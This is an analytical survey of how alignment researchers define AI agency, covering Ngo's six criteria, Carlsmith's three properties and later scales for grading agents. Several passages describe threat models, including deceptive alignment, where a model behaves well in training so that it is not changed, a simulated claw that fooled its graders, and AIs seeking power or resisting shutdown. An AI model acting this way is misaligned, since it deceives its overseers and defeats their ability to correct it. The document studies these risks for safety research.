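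Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second component in benchmark scores after accounting for general capability. This component was of borderline statistical significance and roughly meant being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at maths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's models, relative to their general scores. But the gap in maths may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. So skill at agentic work can differ a little from skill at maths among today's models, but this is far from showing that, say, coherence and scale vary independently.

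### Ngo's selection argument

Even if all six abilities rise together in the systems people have built, a different kind of training might produce some without the others. Ngo argued in *AGI safety from first principles* that agency is a set of capabilities that training has to develop, and that even in very intelligent systems it "won't arise without selection for it". He could imagine language models that learned from text and examples to answer questions no human could, yet had none of the six abilities. He compared them to the human visual system, which does very useful cognition but isn't very goal-directed in its own right.

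Ngo expected very intelligent AIs to acquire the six abilities more easily. But he thought that how agentic the most advanced AIs became would depend on the type of training.

He supported this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that the skills that seem hardest to humans are often the easiest for AIs, and vice versa. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could tidy a child's bedroom. The usual explanation is that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless even though they are very intricate, while abstract reasoning is recent. Ngo inferred that an AI that does scientific research might be easier to build than one that shares deeply ingrained features of human cognition, such as goals and desires. He thought that understanding the world and changing it seem closely linked to us because evolution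 selected our ancestors for acting to improve their situations.

This is fairly weak support. A feature can be ancient without being complicated. For example, the sponge larva moves toward light with only a precursor to a nervous system. The six abilities also aren't all ancient. Comparing plans that run for decades, and caring how they turn out on another continent, are probably about as recent as doing mathematics, so the paradox would suggest that AIs will find them easy. The paradox is a better reason to doubt that AIs will acquire human desires such as hunger or pride by accident, but an AI could have all six of Ngo's abilities without either desire.

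The phrase "selection for it" is also somewhat ambiguous. Ngo may have meant that planning arises only when developers set out to reward it, or that an ability arises only when it helps a system do well in training. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, although pretraining rewards only correct predictions of text. Planning a line presumably helps a model predict poems by people who planned theirs. This example is a small counterexample to the first claim but is consistent with the second. The second claim is much less reassuring, however, because a great many training tasks might reward some planning.

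Two experiments with other abilities support this weaker version. Training a Qwen model on examples of recovering from errors improved its ability to notice its own errors far more than training it on successful runs did. OLMo first detected injected concepts after training on pairs of better and worse responses. In both cases, the abilities a model gained depended on what it was trained on, not just how much.

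### A trained predictor

Selection was also at issue when Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about whether an AI trained to make accurate predictions would seize control of the world.

Suppose an AI has to predict the tosses of a fair coin, and its penalty for each toss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. The best it can do is say 50% each time, for a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. If it could weight the coin to always land heads, it could reduce the penalty to zero. But if it trains on a recording of old tosses, a tendency to tamper with coins doesn't affect its score, so training doesn't favour that tendency. If it can instead move the coin with a robot arm during training, its score improves the first time it happens to nudge the coin towards the result it predicted, so training can favour tampering.

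Kokotajlo's predictor could act, so he had good reason to expect selection for controlling what it observed. But before an AI that learns to weight coins could take over the world, it would have to generalise from controlling the coin to controlling everything else it might need to predict, and acquire the skills to do so. Ngo wanted Kokotajlo to explain how that would happen.

### Pressures towards agency

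Ngo also set out the opposite case in *AGI safety from first principles*. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue their goals in an open-ended environment, and AI developers might take a similar approach by training an agent in a complex simulated 3D world or through long conversations. Agents that thought about the long-term effects of their actions would generally do better, so training would push them towards greater agency.

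Competition could strengthen these abilities further. An agent benefits from considering more plans than its rivals do, over a longer period, and from adapting when they interfere. But Ngo thought the overall effect of many agents interacting was very hard to predict. In humans, such interaction led to altruism, some of which isn't consequentialist.

Chai and Railton make a stronger claim, that agency is a core part of how systems become more intelligent. An agent runs experiments by acting on its expectations, seeing whether they were right, and revising them. They cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers say it improved as they removed human input. Chai and Railton also argue that in nature, intelligence and the agency needed to sustain it had to evolve together.

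AlphaZero learned by acting, but it shows that such learning can require little agency, because it had no more need than AlphaGo to account for anything beyond the board. So learning through action may well favour planning more than self-awareness or scale.

Developers may also want agency for its own sake. Ngo expected economic pressure to favour the types of training that produced the most agentic AIs, because those AIs would be the most useful. The broader the task, the more valuable it is for an AI to find methods it wasn't trained in. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if passengers had to specify its every action. They also cite an IBM and Morning Consult survey of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses, 99% of whom were exploring or developing agents. "Exploring" could mean very little, but the figure fits Ngo's expectation.

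Ngo mentioned one more pressure towards agency, an idea he believed came from Anna Salamon. Agency helps an agent achieve its goals, so an agent that can modify itself has a reason to make itself more agentic, much as people try to procrastinate less.

Still, Ngo thought most safety researchers would prefer to build less agentic AGIs first and use them to help align more agentic ones. One proposal for making AIs less agentic is quantilisation, in which an AI picks at random from, say, the best 5% of its options instead of always taking the best one. Ngo thought a lack of clarity about concepts such as agency had held this work back.

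Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, suggest that developers could adjust such traits one at a time. They would give an AI less persistent memory to make it less committed over time, limit how deeply it plans to reduce its foresight, and restrict the actions it can start by itself. They haven't yet tested their framework in practice, and some adjustments would probably have side effects because Ngo's criteria depend on one another. For instance, limiting an AI to planning one step ahead would also reduce its flexibility, since it would have very little plan to adapt.

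### What has happened since 2020

In 2020 Ngo said he would be surprised if a language model wrote good code and did good mathematics before agentic AGI existed. This is slightly at odds with his own description of language models that answer questions better than any human but have no agency. By September 2021, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he was predicting AIs that were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research, and thought Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky replied that he could accept something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not something designing nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem.

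Language models were writing useful code by 2023, when few people would have called any of them an agentic AGI. This would have surprised Ngo, at least for code. It is evidence for his selection argument, because it suggests that a system can be very useful for intellectual work before it has much agency.

It's harder to say how much of the later progress came from predicting text. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four choices each, so guessing gives a score of 0.25. According to Epoch AI, Claude 2 scored 0.35 in July 2023, and GPT-4o scored 0.49 in August 2024, about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Their developers had relied mainly on text prediction, followed by training on human examples and preferences. Grok 4 scored 0.87 in July 2025, about 83% of the way.

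Between the releases of GPT-4o and Grok 4, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, but the scores don't isolate its effect. Models released a year apart also differ in size and training data. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained this way, scored only 0.50 in the same figures, while the smaller o1-mini scored 0.60.

Reinforcement learning on maths problems also differs from training on agent tasks. Rewarding a model for right answers encourages it to break problems into steps and abandon approaches that aren't working. This trains something like planning and flexibility, but the plans can consist entirely of thinking, as in Ngo's question-answering system. The reward doesn't directly encourage the model to care about what happens next year, or to learn that somebody could switch it off.

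A model that trains on agent tasks has to edit files, run commands and deal with the results, so it has to learn what its own actions do. Companies usually combine these kinds of training in the same model and publish little about the proportions. Controlled comparisons, like the one between recovery examples and successful runs, are therefore better evidence than commercial models' scores of what each kind of training contributes.

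The agents that companies now sell fit Ngo's economic argument, since developers have deliberately trained models to carry out long tasks. But Presgraves found that three such agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, did only scheduled work between tasks. He scored them from public documentation and observed product behaviour, so this is evidence about the products more than the underlying models. A model that waits for instructions may lack any goal that outlasts its task, or the software around it may not run it until a user types something.

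## How alignment researchers received and reworked the list

Ngo's report quickly attracted readers, but most of them responded to its overall argument more than to the six criteria. The discussion website LessWrong added it to its curated posts and called it one of the best plain-language introductions to AI safety. Much of the discussion under the first part was about the title. One reader pointed out that "AI safety" also covers keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and wanted a name that made the threat of extinction clear. Ngo preferred "AGI safety" because even people in the field seldom used the word "extinction".

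Rohin Shah summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of research in the field. He wrote that the more a system's thinking has the six properties, the more goal-directed the system is. This is slightly more definite than Ngo's wording, because it implies that more of any one property makes a system more of an agent. Ngo asked Shah to correct two points in the summary, but neither was about the criteria.

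Some later authors cited the report without using the list. Carlsmith called it the existing analysis most similar to his own and cited it for the second species argument, but didn't mention the six criteria when he defined the kind of AI that worried him. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo wrote with Chan and Mindermann, cites the report only as an example of earlier writing that discussed deep learning very informally. Adam Shimi, who had already questioned the list in the comments, examined it most closely.

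### Five tests for a definition

In 2021 Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the literature on goal-directedness, in AI safety and elsewhere, and drew five tests from it, each based on a recurring intuition. They didn't endorse all the intuitions, but thought that anyone proposing a definition should either satisfy them or explain why they are wrong.

A definition of a goal has to exclude some utility functions, because if they all count, even the twitching robot has a goal. Shah had suggested that "human well-being" should count and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but he didn't know how to draw the line in theory.

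Another test is explainability. The more goal-directed a system is, the better we should be able to predict its behaviour from its goals rather than its mechanism. When a footballer scores, it is easiest to explain the ball's path by Newton's laws, but the player's actions by her wanting her team to win. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor and Shane Legg had turned this comparison into a calculation for paths through toy environments. The calculation attributed a path that went round in circles to a device, since a simple mechanical rule explains it, and a path that went straight to a particular zone to an agent.

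Under the generalisation test, a goal-directed system should adapt when its environment changes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have contrasted goal-directed behaviour with habit for over fifty years. Habit fails the test, as when a cyclist still rides to a bridge that has closed.

Far-sightedness is the idea that a more goal-directed system should consider consequences over a longer time. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found this idea in almost everything they read from AI alignment, but it had no special importance in other fields. A psychologist can call a rat goal-directed if it presses a lever for food it will eat immediately. The three thought alignment researchers cared about the long term because of the dangers they study. An AI that gathers resources or deceives its trainers has to look beyond the immediate result.

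The contrast between fields is only partial, since Rajcic and Søgaard begin their critique by describing the choice of short-term actions for long-term goals as central to human reasoning, and cite a 1955 work by Herbert Simon. Still, the contrast supports the suspicion that scale is on Ngo's list because of his subject, and that a general account of agency could leave it out.

The last test is competence, which the three reviewers divided into how much a system can ultimately achieve and how efficiently it pursues its goal. A bad chess player may want to win as much as a good one, so a system needs only a minimal ability to achieve its goal to count as goal-directed. But a more goal-directed system should move towards its goal more efficiently, given what it believes. Someone who misreads a map and walks briskly the wrong way does well by this standard, but would do worse if they also kept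 stopping along the way.

### How the six criteria did

Ngo's list did well on these tests. Planning and consequentialism together amount to an internal search for good plans, so they let an observer explain a system both by its goals and by its mechanism. Flexibility provides generalisation, and scale is the same as far-sightedness. The three reviewers expected efficiency to follow from planning, consequentialism and flexibility together. They relied on a different part of Ngo's report for what counts as a goal. There he argues that an agent forms its goals out of its own concepts, an idea the reviewers found promising but hard to evaluate because nobody understands well what concepts a neural network forms.

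Two of the criteria correspond to none of the tests. Coherence doesn't come up in the comparison. Self-awareness surprised the reviewers, who had found no other source that made it a condition of goal-directedness. They left open whether it is necessary and kept it out of their tests because so few people agreed on it. The other sources may have omitted it because they had different purposes. Someone who wants to explain a chess program has no reason to ask whether it knows about the computer it runs on. Self-awareness mattered to Ngo because an AI can't protect itself from people unless it knows they could switch it off.

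The main complaint about Ngo's list was that it covers how goal-directedness emerges more than what it leads a system to do, which makes it less useful for prediction than Dennett's intentional stance. Ngo replied that he wanted to predict the behaviour of agents nobody had observed yet, from the way people would train them. There were no AGIs to study, and an AGI might behave well to mislead the people watching it, so its past behaviour would be a poor guide. If people did build a dangerous agent, they would also need to know what in its training had made it dangerous.

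Shimi wanted to settle on a definition first and study training afterwards, while Ngo thought researchers had to do both together, adjusting the definition with each example. He added that the examples should be systems people could build, which excludes thought experiments such as the giant lookup table.

The list is also less useful for training than this defence suggests. It names six things to look for in a trained system but doesn't explain which training produces them. Ngo explains that in his arguments about selection and competition, which would apply just as well to a different list.

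The review ended by preferring two other proposals, both based on behaviour. One treats a system as goal-directed if maximising some utility function is the most efficient description of what it does. MacDermott and colleagues later built their measure on a similar idea. The other, by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, is a formal definition of "goal-directed intelligence". Let a policy π be a complete rule for what a system does in every situation, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. Then π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of prior beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, by U and ζ, satisfies

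K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g,

where D measures how far ζ is from a standard set of prior beliefs ζ₀. Roughly, the goal has to be much simpler than any program that could match the system at achieving it. Suppose D is zero, describing the goal takes 300 bits, and the shortest program that does as well as the system takes 5,000. Then g is 4,700.

The twitching robot scores almost zero, because the utility function that makes its twitches optimal takes about as many bits as the twitches themselves. The lookup table scores exactly as high as the planner it copies, because the two respond to every situation in the same way. They therefore have the same policy, and the score doesn't depend on how a system produces its policy. Anyone who thinks the table is just as dangerous as the planner will like that result. But the definition doesn't mention the long term, and the shortest program for a given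 behaviour is in general impossible to compute, so the definition doesn't help much with an actual neural network. The reviewers worried that such a compressed definition needs more work before anyone can judge it.

### Intuitions or the risk argument

Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed with the whole method of collecting what people seem to mean by goal-directedness. He wanted a definition under which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense, and if none exists, he wrote, "great! Those arguments are wrong then."

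Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition makes the risk arguments work. He preferred to clarify the ideas people already have in mind when they talk about goals, and then see whether the arguments still work. Kokotajlo thought that if they didn't, this would be weaker evidence against them than a failed search for any concept that makes them work. Shah thought the five tests might be useful for finding definitions, but said he would choose the definition that makes the risk argument work best.

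Choosing a definition this way can strengthen one step of the argument while weakening another. If "agent" meant "system that will seek power", it would be trivial that misaligned agents seek power, but much harder to show that people will build agents, which is Ngo's second premise and the one he already trusted least. Shimi's method could instead produce a definition that fits everyone's intuitions about rats and chess programs but is irrelevant to the danger.

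In a later post, Shimi explained that he had tried working backwards from the risk arguments and given up. He had looked at Omohundro's reasons for expecting AIs to improve themselves and become more rational, but could extract only that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goals, which was the idea he was trying to define.

Ngo answered that the two approaches were hardly distinct. If Shimi used only intuitions about human goals, he would miss important ideas, and if he used intuitions about superintelligences, he was already working backwards from the risk. Ngo also thought it was bad philosophy to look for one fundamental property, because agency has no formal definition, any more than tables or democracy do. He thought the best way to understand such a concept was to treat it as a loose cluster of traits, work out which are most useful to include and how they interact,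 and then do the same for each trait. Philosophers call this "conceptual engineering".

He described his own approach in four steps:

1. People could build AGIs that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves something like agency.
2. Those AGIs would have certain kinds of thinking in common, such as making long-term plans and pursuing convergent instrumental goals.
3. By studying this thinking, we can identify traits that add a lot to the danger but little to what the AGI can do.
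4. We can then try to design training that prevents some of those traits from arising.

This is the closest Ngo came to explaining why he chose the six criteria, and it fits the idea that each removes an obstacle between having a goal and seeking power. It also gives a way to judge the criteria. Planning and flexibility are poor candidates for the third step, because an AI without them would be bad at most of the work people want from it. Scale is a better candidate, because an AI can help prove theorems or repair software without caring what happens in ten years, though an AI that runs a large company probably needs to care.

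Shimi admitted that his distinction between the two approaches was getting "shakier by the day", but he still believed there was a basic concept of goal-directedness that researchers could find first and then adapt to AI alignment. He thought researchers were still on the third step and didn't understand the traits well enough to start the fourth.

### The objection from emotion

A reader of Ngo's report complained that the list has no emotional component. The only agents we know of are living things, the reader argued, and their agency is tied to pain, pleasure and the warmth of belonging to a group. People plan ahead and care about distant results partly because they want to survive and they understand how much they depend on other living things. The reader worried that an AI that felt none of this might use up everything around it.

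This isn't convincing as an argument about what agency is. Fear helps a deer avoid bad outcomes, but a chess program avoids them without fear. Emotions may be how animals do some of the things on Ngo's list, and a machine may do them differently.

The philosophy of biology offers a stronger version of the objection. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde define an agent as a system that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, actively regulates its exchanges with them, and can succeed or fail at this by some norm of its own. The simplest cell-like organism can qualify because it maintains itself. A person's involuntary tremor doesn't, because a tremor can't succeed or fail. A program that only optimises a function its designers fixed isn't an agent either, because the norm comes from outside the program. On this account, adding more planning or foresight to such a program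 wouldn't make it an agent.

Ngo can accept this as a good account of living things and still leave it out of his list. A system whose designers gave it a goal could take control of a country as effectively as one whose goal grew out of its need to stay alive. The reader's point about compassion is also a reason for concern about AI, but it is about what an agent wants, which Ngo's list deliberately leaves open.

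The reader also worried that an AGI might displace humanity "on autopilot", without much agency in Ngo's sense, and that malicious people might misuse AI. Ngo had largely set aside the first worry when he focused on AIs that seek power intentionally. Both worries are reasons not to treat a low score on the criteria as proof that a system is safe, though neither shows that the criteria are wrong.

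### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith wanted to assign a probability to each step in an argument for catastrophe, so a set of sliding scales wouldn't have been enough. He needed a kind of AI that people would either be able to build by a certain date or not. He settled on systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
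- Agentic planning: it has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out plans for achieving them, and carries those plans out.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to predict fairly accurately what would happen if it gained power over people and the real world, and kept it.

In 2021 he put the chance that such systems would be possible and affordable before 2070 at about 65%.

Agentic planning combines Ngo's planning and consequentialism. A system that plans this way uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its own criteria. Carlsmith avoids the dispute over what it means to represent a goal by requiring only that the system do something close enough to this that we can predict its behavior in the same way. AlphaGo and various self-driving cars qualify, but thermostats, forest fires and randomly twitching robots don't.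 A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify on that basis alone, because it may not be choosing its words to promote any objective.

Strategic awareness combines the parts of self-awareness that matter for power with broad knowledge of the world. The system should be able to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It also has to use the models behind these predictions when it plans. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because its models cover only the Go board. The warehouse planner that learned what happens to robot 7 when a server loses power has a small part of strategic awareness, but it can't predict how people would react if it locked the server room.

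Carlsmith doesn't assume that the system plans in this way all the time, maximises expected utility, or keeps the same objectives across circumstances. Its objectives needn't be long-term, and it can consist of many interacting parts that aren't planners themselves. So he requires neither scale nor coherence in Ngo's sense. He takes up long-term objectives later, when he discusses how people might control what an AI aims at.

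Leaving out scale matters because the three properties don't by themselves give a system a reason to seek power. A planner that wants only to finish tonight's stocktaking may understand how it could take over the company but have nothing to gain from doing so before morning. Carlsmith therefore needs separate premises about what AIs will want and what they will do when deployed. Ngo's list covers more of what a system wants, because a system scores highly on scale only if distant effects matter to it.

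Carlsmith was also unsure how much of the economy would need such systems. Translating text and classifying proteins don't seem to require strategic awareness, and specialised systems may need it less. But he thought that planning and strategic awareness were useful for many tasks, that training a planner might be the most efficient way to get a capable system, and that both properties might arise as by-products of sophistication. The last possibility conflicts most with Ngo's claim that agency won't arise without selection for it.

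*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* (x-risk is short for existential risk) uses his report as its representative case of a threat from AI agents, and he was still relying on his list of three properties in a 2025 essay.

### Ngo's second attempt

In their 2022 paper, Ngo and colleagues considered one way of building AGI rather than the general question of what makes a system an agent. Developers would pretrain a large network and then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its outputs determine its rewards. Ngo and colleagues argued that an AGI built this way could learn to exploit those rewards, acquire misaligned goals and seek power.

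Ngo and colleagues replaced self-awareness with situational awareness, a term they took from Ajeya Cotra. A model with a lot of it would know that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware, how people probably trained it, and which behaviour its supervisors would dislike. It would also use this knowledge when choosing what to do. Ngo and colleagues stress that researchers can test for situational awareness by observing a model's behaviour.

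Ngo's original criterion did not include knowledge about supervisors. This knowledge matters because feedback has flaws. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. It learned this without understanding that it was deceiving anyone. A model that understood its supervisors could exploit their mistakes where they were unlikely to check, while behaving well elsewhere.

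In a later version of the paper, they report that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about things like its architecture and training. When they asked whether news articles could have been in its pretraining data, it classified all of them correctly. It could often do this without any dates, for instance from a mention of somebody's new job. A model could use such clues to work out that its training was over, but the test covered only pretraining data, and the end of fine-tuning may be harder to detect.

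Planning and consequentialism became "planning towards internally-represented goals", which means consistently selecting behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many sequences of actions and looks for the one with the highest total predicted reward. It uses one learned model to predict what each sequence will lead to and another to predict the reward.

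Separating the two models shows why greater competence doesn't always help. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to value full shelves because, in training, the shelves were full whenever customers had what they wanted. If it also predicts badly, it may fail to fill the shelves, but with better predictions it will fill them very effectively with things nobody buys.

Ngo had objected to the phrase "explicitly represented" in the definition of a mesa-optimiser, but his own definition used "internally-represented". The new phrase is weaker because it also covers implicit representations that play the same role as PlaNet's reward model. Someone still has to decide when a pattern inside a network plays that role, which is close to the difficulty that Shimi thought the original list had hidden. Ngo and colleagues claimed only that such goals would become much more common, not that existing networks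 clearly had them.

Scale became a property of goals. A "broadly-scoped" goal applies to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. This definition covers more than space and time, and includes part of flexibility, since the goal still guides the agent in new situations. The example given is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and which then also followed them in French. It seems to have learned something more general than obeying English sentences. This kind of breadth is harmless, though, and doesn't show that a model's goals will also come to extend over decades.

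The paper also adds a reason, missing from the original list, to care about time horizons. Suppose a model has learned to want people to buy a certain brand of shoes, and its trainers penalise it whenever it recommends the brand. If it considers only its current answer, it will keep recommending the brand until training removes the habit. If it cares about sales after its release and knows it is in training, it has a reason to give the answers its trainers want, so that they don't change it. Its good behaviour then earns rewards, which can reinforce the goal behind it. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It needs both situational awareness and a long horizon, so an AI with only one of them would be much easier to correct.

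### Getting the parts from different systems

Lists like these can suggest that one system must have all the abilities. A 2024 essay on decomposing agency argues that people assume this because humans are their main example of agents. It uses the example of someone making a cup of tea to explain four things an agent needs. She has a goal (to have some tea), the capacity to carry out a plan (her hands and legs), situational awareness (she knows where she and the kettle are and what making tea involves), and the ability to plan (she decides to go downstairs and put the kettle on).

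People already get these abilities from each other. Someone who describes a problem to a coach and asks what to do borrows only the ability to plan. A doctor who diagnoses an illness and prescribes pills supplies the understanding and the plan, while the patient supplies the goal and takes the pills at home. When a doctor treats someone in a coma according to that person's wishes, the patient supplies only the goal.

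AI agents built around language models work in a similar way. Software gives the model a written goal, the model does much of the planning, and other programs let it send emails or run code. The essay calls whatever connects the parts "scaffolding". The ability to act is the clearest addition to Ngo's list, which covers only how a system thinks. An AI with no way to affect anything could in principle score highly on all six criteria.

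The arrangement might be safer if developers could build a planner with no goals of its own. People can do something similar, such as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. But according to the essay, it might be hard in practice to train a powerful general planner without also giving it goals, which could then distort its plans. Whether that happens depends on training, so dividing an agent into parts on paper can't show whether its planner would have goals.

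One reader doubted that the parts are as separate as they look. An effective agent plans how to find things out. A detective, for example, chooses which witness to see next according to what she is trying to prove, so her awareness depends on her goal and her plans. The reader expected parts that had developed together to work better than parts combined at will, in which case competition might favour unified agents even if divided ones are possible.

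Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively in a single system, and they suggest modelling it instead as something that emerges from many agents interacting over time.

The table compares each of Ngo's criteria with three of these accounts. Carlsmith cites the 2020 report, as do Ngo and colleagues, but not as the source of their own lists, so the similarities may come from a shared interest in AIs that seek power.

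| Ngo's criterion | Carlsmith | Ngo and colleagues | 2024 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Part of strategic awareness | Part of situational awareness | Partly covered by situational awareness |
| Planning | Part of agentic planning | Part of planning towards goals | Planning capacity |
| Consequentialism | Part of agentic planning | Part of planning towards goals | Divided between goals and planning capacity |
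| Scale | Not required | Broad scope of goals | Not included |
| Coherence | Not required | Several goals allowed | Scaffolding connects separate parts |
| Flexibility | A matter of degree within planning | Goals that apply in new situations | Not included |
| Additions | Advanced capability, understanding of power | Knowledge of training and supervisors, misaligned goals | Capacity to act |

None of the three accounts keeps coherence as a separate requirement. Ngo and colleagues don't explain why they left it out, but one of their examples suggests a reason. Suppose an AI has learned to value both honesty and making as much money as possible, and can think of many ways to make money. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, some of its schemes will probably meet its standard of honesty but not ours. The AI can still act when its two goals conflict, because it can look for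 plans that satisfy both.

An agent's components still need some unity. A hotel AI can't carry out its best plan if its pricing component sells the rooms that the plan requires it to hold, however well it understands power. Carlsmith covers this case by requiring his planners to execute their plans as well as make them.

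## Later scales for grading AI agents

Carlsmith's and Ngo's lists describe AIs that might one day seek power. From 2023 onwards, other researchers drew up scales for AI agents already in use or soon to be, mostly to help companies and regulators decide how closely to supervise these agents. These scales focus less on how a system thinks and more on where it operates, because a regulator usually can't inspect a commercial model's internals but can find out what the model has access to and who checks its work.

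### Task and setting

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency:

- Underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
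- Long-term planning: how far its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict things a long way ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, and write the review, while a more agentic system would need only the topic.

The first two characteristics, underspecification and directness of impact, depend heavily on how people use a system. Suppose a hotel has a language model answer its guests' emails. At first, a receptionist tells the model what each reply should contain and checks it before sending it. Later, the manager just tells the model to keep the guests happy and lets it send its own replies. Both characteristics have increased, although nobody has changed the model. The model does need some ability to handle the underspecified task, since it has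 to work out what would please a guest. But it would score higher on Ngo's list only if the new task made it think differently, for instance by planning further ahead.

Chan and his co-authors had good reason to include the setting, because they were trying to anticipate harm, and a model that sends its own emails can do harm before anyone notices. By their standard, many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they affect only the product they are making. The definition of long-term planning seems too loose, though, since a climate model that predicts a century ahead would score well without making any plans.

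OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agentic AI systems defines them by their ability to pursue goals over a long period without anyone specifying their behaviour in advance. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes Singapore's January 2026 framework, which describes agentic AI as systems that "can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives". The framework states that there is no consensus on what an agent is. It assumes that a user supplies the goal, whereas Ngo was worried about goals that nobody chose.

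### Autonomy, reach and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare OpenAI's definition with six others and propose four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. They don't require an agent to have human-like mental states. By contrast, they say, the philosopher Leonard Dung and others hold that agency means acting intentionally on states such as beliefs and desires.

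Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Its levels come from a scale for self-driving cars. At level 1 a system automates one task while a person directly oversees the rest, at level 3 it does most tasks but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't think developers should aim for level 5 unless the system's effects are contained and its abilities are limited and aligned.

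Efficacy combines how much control a system has with how much its environment matters. Systems that can only observe get 0. The levels for all other systems follow the formula

E = c + e,

where c is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive control. The value of e is 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for one in which the system acts only through people, and 2 for the physical world. A robot vacuum cleaner might therefore get 1 + 2 = 3, the same as a program with complete control over a simulated planet. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these levels initial guidance and say that the weights may need to change.

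Goal complexity runs from pursuing one goal directly, through balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring it by the length of the shortest description of the goal and what counts as achieving it. This conflicts with Vanessa Kosoy's definition, in which a longer goal description lowers the score of a given behaviour. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is a very short description, but pursuing that goal could take thousands of subgoals. The levels mostly reflect how hard a goal is to pursue, so the number of subgoals seems a better measure than the length of the description.

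Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Few of the seven definitions mention it explicitly, but it matters to regulators because a more general system can replace more workers and cause trouble in more industries.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the four dimensions to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
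| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

They call each row an "agentic profile" and don't add up the numbers, so they don't have to decide how many points of generality are worth a point of autonomy. AlphaGo gets the same autonomy score as Claude because it plays whole games without help. This score fits the definition of autonomy, but it shows how little autonomy has to do with Ngo's criteria, since AlphaGo's model of the world contains only Go.

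### Acting without a prompt

Presgraves argues that capability tests don't measure whether an AI agent acts without being given a task, and that a system which can finish very long tasks but never starts anything is highly capable but minimally agentic. His Autonomous Agency Scale grades seven dimensions: self-awareness, goal formation, thinking without being prompted, keeping a memory and identity over time, responding to surroundings and using tools, social agency (dealing with people), and creating things.

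Each dimension has six levels. At level 0 a system is dormant, at level 1 it responds to explicit triggers, and at level 2 it follows fixed rules or schedules. At level 3 it adapts to its context, at level 4 it initiates actions based on its own internal state, and at level 5 it sets and revises its own goals. A system gets one set of scores for when someone is using it and another for when it is idle, and Presgraves averages each set separately.

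To reach level 4 in idle periods, a system has to pass what he calls the Idle-Gap Test by still doing something when every prompt, schedule and outside event is removed. An internal clock is allowed if it only gives the system time to compute and what the system does comes from its internal state. A system that posts a quotation every hour fails, but one that runs regularly and shares something from its internal state passes.

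The exception for clocks is hard to apply. A music player that wakes every hour and picks a song with a random number generator would arguably pass, though it has no goals, because its choice comes from its internal state and can't be predicted from the clock. The exception matters because the only system that passed was Airi, the AI companion Presgraves built. Airi's idle average is 3.86, with six scores of 4 and one of 3. Presgraves accepts that a rater who rejected the exception would cap the affected scores at 2. If all six 4s were affected, the average would fall to 2.14, not far above the 1.86 of Hermes, an agent that works at night on a fixed schedule.

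The self-awareness levels measure something quite different from Ngo's criterion. A system scores 2 for reciting built-in facts about its identity and limitations, 3 for accurately modelling its current state and abilities, and 4 for defending a continuous identity and reflecting on its own thinking. The warehouse planner that learned that robot 7 depends on a certain server has the knowledge Ngo cared about, but it would score poorly here because it has no identity to defend.

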